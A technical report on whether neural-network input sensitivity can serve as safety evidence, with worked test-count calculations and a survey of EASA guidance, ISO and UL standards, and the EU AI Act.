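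To meet the railway target, the six detectors must share fewer than 1.2 misses per million obstacles. Showing this directly would take 2.5 million obstacles without a shared miss. One train encountering two obstacles a day would need about 3,400 years to reach that number.

The tests also have to be independent and represent the operational profile. Thirty consecutive frames of the same pedestrian provide little more evidence than one test.

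Sensitivity can't replace these tests unless engineers know what failure rate to expect at a given level of sensitivity. To learn that networks below some level of sensitivity fail less often than p, researchers need comparison networks whose failure rates are known that precisely, which takes about 3/p tests per network. The new network must also resemble the comparison networks. In the largest study of invariance, predictions of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet shifts were off by 12 percentage points on average, so they are too inaccurate to show a failure rate of 0.1%.

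A validated link between sensitivity and failure could still reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose an engineer considers a new network equally likely to have a failure rate of 0.0001 or 0.01. The engineer needs 296 tests without a failure to be 95% sure of the lower rate. If low sensitivity is known to be four times as common among good networks as among bad ones, finding it in this network cuts the number to 157. But if that is wrong and low sensitivity is equally common in both groups, the engineer should be only 83% sure after those 157 tests.

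Using sensitivity to choose which inputs to label is safer. In the three-cell example, 1,000 random tests would include only about 10 in fog at night, and the estimated failure rate would have a standard error of 0.0017. With 410 tests on clear days, 408 in rain and 182 in fog at night, and the results weighted by how common each condition is, the standard error falls to 0.0007. Random testing would need about six times as many tests to match this.

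Testers could use sensitivity measurements to decide which conditions need the extra tests. If they chose the wrong conditions, the estimate would be less precise but still right on average, as long as the weights were correct and they sampled randomly within each condition. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work that uses other signs of likely errors to select tests in this way.

### Preferring the less sensitive model

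Sensitivity evidence can most easily support the claim that one model is preferable to the other candidates, because in AMLAS the candidates have already met the safety requirements. Engineers need evidence that the sensitivity measure ranked similar networks correctly under the kind of shift they expect. The candidates should also have about the same accuracy on familiar data. Otherwise, the sensitivity measure may only reflect differences in accuracy, as the comparison of 13 networks on corrupted images suggests.

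The claim would fail if labelled images from the new conditions favoured the other model. Collecting these images may be practical, since about 700 are usually enough to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 15%. The argument also fails if the less sensitive model does worse on the objects that matter most, such as one-way signs for the ground robot, or if it misses the same car for longer.

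### Treating an input with caution

A sensitivity-based monitor has to catch errors that the network's confidence score misses. Engineers need to show this on labelled failures from the intended operating conditions, including frames where the detector reports nothing. They also need to show that the alarms are useful at the real failure rate, because even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare.

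The car then needs a safe response and enough time to carry it out. In the stopped-car example, the 14 missed frames last 1.4 seconds. A monitor that checks nine altered copies of each frame has to run the detector ten times per frame and still leave the car time to brake. Stopping isn't always safe, because a car that stops unexpectedly can cause a rear-end collision, as Paterson and colleagues point out.

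Persistent errors are the most important defeater. A monitor could flag 80% of the frames in which the detector misses a car but catch none of the dangerous series of misses, if the remaining 20% all came from unusual cars that the detector misses in every frame. The monitor's designers should therefore measure how many dangerous series it interrupts in time, as well as how many bad frames it flags.

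### Calling a system safe enough

Showing that a system is safe enough takes much more than a sensitivity score. The people making the case have to identify the hazards, agree on a tolerable rate for each, and estimate how often the risky situations occur. They also need enough independent tests to put an upper bound on the failure rate in each situation, evidence about errors that persist or affect several components, and a plan for detecting changes in how the system is used.

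Proofs about regions of input space can reduce this work if people know the correct answers in those regions. Suppose engineers have proved that a network is correct in regions that receive 90% of its inputs. To keep the overall failure rate below 0.001, they only need to show a rate below 0.01 on the remaining 10%, which takes about 300 successful tests instead of 3,000. They would still have to collect about 3,000 inputs to find those 300, but they would only need to label the 300. For camera images, no current method can prove correctness for anywhere near 90% of inputs.

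A single overlooked hazard can invalidate a safety argument. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a new hazard discovered during deployment. A test that counted only correct diagnoses would have recorded this as a success. A change in the operational profile can also invalidate the argument, for example if fog becomes more common.

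### Cheap evidence that developers can game

The best argument for using sensitivity is that measuring it takes little time and no labels. Engineers can measure it on every new version of a network, using footage from the vehicle. In the AMLAS example, they have to convert the detector to a lighter format that stores its weights less precisely. If sensitivity rose suddenly after the conversion, they would have good reason to investigate before rerunning the full tests.

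High sensitivity can also prove that a network makes errors. If brightening a photograph slightly changes the network's answer but not the correct label, at least one of the two answers is wrong. If this happens for 6% of photographs, the error rates on the original and brightened versions add up to at least 6%, so their average is at least 3%. Calculating this minimum doesn't require labeling the photographs, only confirming that the brightening preserves the correct label. The test can refute a claim of 1% error on such images, but it can't confirm the claim, because the network may give the same wrong answer to both versions.

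The main argument against using sensitivity as evidence is that developers can improve the score without making the system safer. For example, they can shrink the logits, which leaves every predicted class the same. Training on the image changes that the testers use can improve a stability score without helping in other conditions. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improved the estimated failure rate but nearly doubled the errors on ordinary images.

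A correlation between sensitivity and failure, measured on networks not trained for low sensitivity, may disappear once developers train for it. AMLAS requires developers to work without seeing the verification data, and testers could likewise withhold the image changes used to measure sensitivity. If the developers did train for low sensitivity, testers would need to check again, on networks trained the same way, that sensitivity predicts failure.

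## What certification rules ask for

Certification authorities decide what evidence a manufacturer must provide before a safety-critical system can enter service. Under European aviation guidance, manufacturers should show that a network's output stays stable when its input changes slightly. A sensitivity measurement can count as evidence of this, but it addresses only one of several objectives, and manufacturers propose their own limits on how much the output may change.

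### Rules, standards, guidance and drafts

As of December 2026, most of the detailed requirements for neural networks are in guidance and drafts:

- Binding rules: EU aviation law already sets general safety requirements for aircraft systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, considers them valid for systems with neural networks, but expects to need new ways of showing compliance. The EU AI Act, which covers many sectors, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in phases.
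- Published standards: these include ISO/IEC 24029-2 on formal methods for neural networks, and ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 for road vehicles. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.
- Guidance: EASA's concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02, dates from March 2024. It isn't binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.
- Drafts: these include EASA's proposed AI specifications, Issue 03 of its concept paper, the joint aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983, and ISO/IEC 24029-3.

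EASA published its proposed specifications in November 2025 as NPA 2025-07 and describes them on its proposal page as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) mentions a second proposal planned for 2026, but EASA (2026) listed only the first in a summary of recent work it presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September.

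In its terms of reference, EASA bases this rulemaking on Issue 02 of the concept paper, so its objectives are a good guide to what later rules may contain. EASA released proposed Issue 03 in June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. EASA (2026) says Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and systems that can operate without a human present.

### Stability and robustness in EASA's guidance

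The concept paper has separate objectives for three properties that are easy to confuse:

- Stability of the learning algorithm (objective LM-11) is how little the trained network changes when the training data or the random starting weights change.
- Stability of the trained model (LM-12) is how little its output changes when the input fluctuates, for example because of sensor noise.
- Robustness (LM-13) is how well the model works in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog. Tests must also include out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial examples.

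Input sensitivity falls under EASA's objective LM-12, which covers the stability of the trained model. EASA expects manufacturers to choose the stability metric and the acceptable level themselves, and to test with perturbations as large as those the system will encounter in operation. A Jacobian norm is not enough on its own because it describes only the effect of very small changes. A better test would add realistic sensor noise to the input and measure how much the output changes.

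The requirement for realistic perturbations also limits the use of formal proofs. EASA calls formal methods promising for LM-13 but notes they currently seem limited to local evaluations. The runway proofs described earlier covered noise up to about a fifth of one brightness level, which is probably less than the noise of a real camera.

Manufacturers have to repeat the stability and robustness tests after converting the network to run on the aircraft's hardware.

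### Generalisation bounds

Under Objective LM-04, applicants should provide a quantifiable generalisation bound, which is a limit on how much worse the network may perform in operation than during development. EASA developed this idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software. Their first joint report, from 2020, examined generalisation and proposed a "W-shaped" development process, which follows the usual sequence of specifying, building and verifying a system but adds steps for managing data, training the network and checking the result.

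As an example of a bound, EASA gives

generalisation gap < √((d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The VC dimension d is the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. If d is one million, reducing the bound to 0.01 takes about 124 billion training examples. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks unless the manufacturer has an unreasonable amount of data.

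A manufacturer can instead derive a bound from test data. For one fixed network, about 15,000 independent test images are enough to show with 95% confidence that its true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured rate. This holds regardless of the network's size or sensitivity.

EASA expected more practical methods from MLEAP, an EU-funded research project on generalisation, data quality and robustness. EASA's slides describe the project's aim as finding concrete ways to meet the main objectives for machine learning. The concept paper already draws on MLEAP's interim report for ways to check whether a dataset is complete, such as looking for gaps in a two-dimensional plot of the data, but concludes that such checks usually still need extensive expert judgement.

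### Monitoring for unusual inputs

A bound from test data applies only if the inputs in use come from the same source as the test images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the second joint report, therefore treats monitoring the input distribution as essential to any performance guarantee. The report covers work from 2020 and 2021 on a camera system that detects other aircraft.

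One of several objectives in EASA's concept paper, EXP-05, requires the system to check that its inputs are within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution. Checking ranges alone can miss unusual combinations. For example, a low sun and a wet runway may each be common in the training data but rarely occur together.

EXP-07 also requires the system to check that its confidence in each output is high enough. This check is closer to failure prediction, so the two checks complement each other.

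A sensitivity score could in principle contribute to either check. For EXP-05, the manufacturer would have to show that the score identifies unusual inputs, and for EXP-07, that it identifies wrong outputs.

### A camera that guides landings

The concept paper applies its objectives to Daedalean's Visual Landing System, which helps pilots of small aircraft land on hard runways in clear daytime weather. The system works in four steps:

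1. A camera on the nose of the aircraft films the view ahead.
2. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in an image of 512 by 512 pixels.
3. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from the corners and smooths it over time.
4. A display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path, along with a measure of uncertainty.

The table sets out how a sensitivity measurement could help with each objective.

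| Objective | What sensitivity could contribute | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm (LM-11) | Nothing directly | Whether retraining gives a similar network |
| Stability of the trained model (LM-12) | How far noise moves the detected corners | Whether the corners were right to begin with |
| Robustness (LM-13) | A way to search for adversarial examples | Accuracy in haze or glare |
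| Generalisation (LM-04, LM-14) | No useful bound | Accuracy on new runways |
| Input monitoring (EXP-05) | A possible score for unusual images | Errors on ordinary images |
| Confidence monitoring (EXP-07) | A possible warning of errors | Stable but wrong corners |
| Stability on the aircraft's hardware (IMP-09) | A comparison before and after conversion | Errors that both versions make |

For LM-12, the engineer needs to know how corner movements affect the guidance. Suppose each pixel covers an angle of 0.0005 radians and noise moves a corner by 1.5 pixels. This shifts the corner's apparent position by 0.75 metres at a distance of 1 kilometre from the runway, and by 3 metres at 4 kilometres. The same sensitivity in pixels can therefore be acceptable close to the runway but too high further out.

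EASA refers to a "sensitivity analysis" in a US Federal Aviation Administration report. That analysis measured how errors in the network's output affect the calculated position, not how changes in the image affect the output. Measuring both would show how much camera noise alters the guidance the pilot sees.

For LM-12 and LM-13, EASA's summary mentions only this analysis and saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the output. It doesn't describe a test with noisy images, so the example doesn't show how EASA would judge one.

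EASA expects stability tests to cover the whole operational design domain, which would take many images. It lists eight main parameters: altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance, time of day, weather, brightness and contrast. With five levels of each, there are 390,625 combinations. EASA expects performance tests to cover every pair of parameters, which takes far fewer images because there are only 700 pairs of values and each image covers 28 of them.

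Engineers can run stability tests on unlabelled flight footage, whereas for accuracy tests, someone has to mark the four runway corners in every image. The eight parameters still don't describe everything in an image, and EASA notes that nobody can list every possible background.

To test generalisation, Daedalean ran the network on runways absent from the training data. This is a more direct test than measuring sensitivity, because stable answers can still be wrong.

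One part of the case does use an input gradient. Daedalean used ODIN, the detection method described earlier, to check whether its data represented the operating conditions. A larger gradient raises ODIN's familiarity score, so this use doesn't support treating high sensitivity as a warning sign.

The landing system switches off its guidance if it detects an unusual image or its uncertainty is too high. This is reasonable because the pilot can see the runway and land without help. If the system controlled an autopilot, losing guidance close to the ground could itself be dangerous.

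### The joint aviation standard

The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are developing ED-324/ARP6983, a more detailed standard for machine learning. Their 2025 presentation describes the seventh draft, which was then out for ballot and consultation. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still called the standard "forthcoming".

The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change in use. It will also be limited to design assurance level C for aircraft systems. These levels run from A, for systems whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for systems whose failure has no effect on safety.

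This limit could exclude the landing system, which EASA says could contribute to failures classed as hazardous. Such failures usually require level B. Daedalean might still be able to use the standard if independent components reduced the level required of the network. Christensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which conventional development methods were compatible with machine learning up to level C, for example in recognising runway signs. They say standard verification methods are insufficient above that level.

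### Error rates and safety levels

It has been clear for some time that neural networks make errors more often than critical systems can tolerate failures. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compared the error rates of the best image classifiers of the time with approximate failure rates for the aviation levels. At ten images per second, a network processes 36,000 images an hour. The third column of the table shows how rare errors would have to be if every misclassified image caused a failure. The last column shows the failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence.

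| Aviation level | Tolerable failures per hour | Allowed errors | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 36 trillion images | 3 billion |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 360 billion images | 30 million |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3.6 billion images | 300,000 |
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 36 million images | 3,000 |

In 2020, the best ImageNet classifiers gave the wrong first answer for more than 10% of images, and their top five answers did not include the correct one for more than 1%. Lohn concluded that AI had a reliability problem as well as a testing problem.

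Networks tested in 2026 still make errors far more often than the limits in the table permit. The LiDAR detector described in the section on object detectors missed at least one road user ahead of the car in 15.25% of frames. The collision-avoidance networks that Christensen and colleagues trained got 0.35% of collision-avoidance table entries wrong for turning advice and 2.23% for climbing advice. If an aircraft used one random entry per second, the networks alone would give about 13 wrong answers an hour for turning and 80 for climbing. These tasks differ from classifying ImageNet photographs, so the figures don't show how much networks have improved since 2020.

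The comparison is deliberately rough. Lohn points out that the aviation software standard DO-178C doesn't treat software errors as random failures with a measurable rate. A system can also be much more reliable than the network it contains. For example, Christensen and colleagues' lookup table corrects every wrong entry, and tracking software can ignore a single missed frame.

But even with tracking, the failure rate may still be too high for certification. In the earlier example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle, the upper limit on the crash rate was about one every 125 hours. Lohn puts the least demanding automotive level at about one failure in a million hours, so that limit is 8,000 times too high.

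Lohn also argues that detecting unusual inputs is most useful when a person can take over. This is true of the landing system and of many driver-assistance systems, but less so of fully automated vehicles.

### Road vehicles

Car manufacturers use a different set of standards, including ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions. It sets a safety level based on how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs, and how easily the driver can control it.

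A detector can also miss a pedestrian in fog without any malfunction. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards caused by the limitations of a system that is working as designed. Manufacturers have to look for conditions that trigger these hazards, such as glare or heavy rain. Sensitivity measurements could help them choose which conditions to test, but manufacturers would then need to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

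ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. UL 4600 describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. Both allow a manufacturer to use sensitivity evidence as part of a wider argument if it can explain why the result matters for safety.

### International standards and the AI Act

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods. The draft of Part 3 defines stability as an AI system's ability to keep its output the same under specified input changes.

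The label flip rate measures stability in this sense almost directly. But the definition doesn't require correct outputs, so manufacturers would need separate evidence of accuracy.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers may need to prevent, but sets no numerical limit on sensitivity. A sensitivity test could support a claim of robustness, but accuracy would need separate evidence.

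Under the original text of the EU AI Act, the requirements were to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in certain regulated products from August 2027. The European Commission proposed later dates in November 2025, so manufacturers need to check the current version of the Act. In aviation, the requirements take effect through the sector's own rules, so EASA is preparing new specifications.

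### Certified products

*EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reports that EASA's AI programme manager said in October 2024 that the agency had a framework for certifying, in 2025, an AI system that assists a human operator. The summary EASA presented in September 2026 of its guidance, research and proposed rules doesn't name a certified product, so it gives no example of an approval based even partly on sensitivity or robustness evidence.
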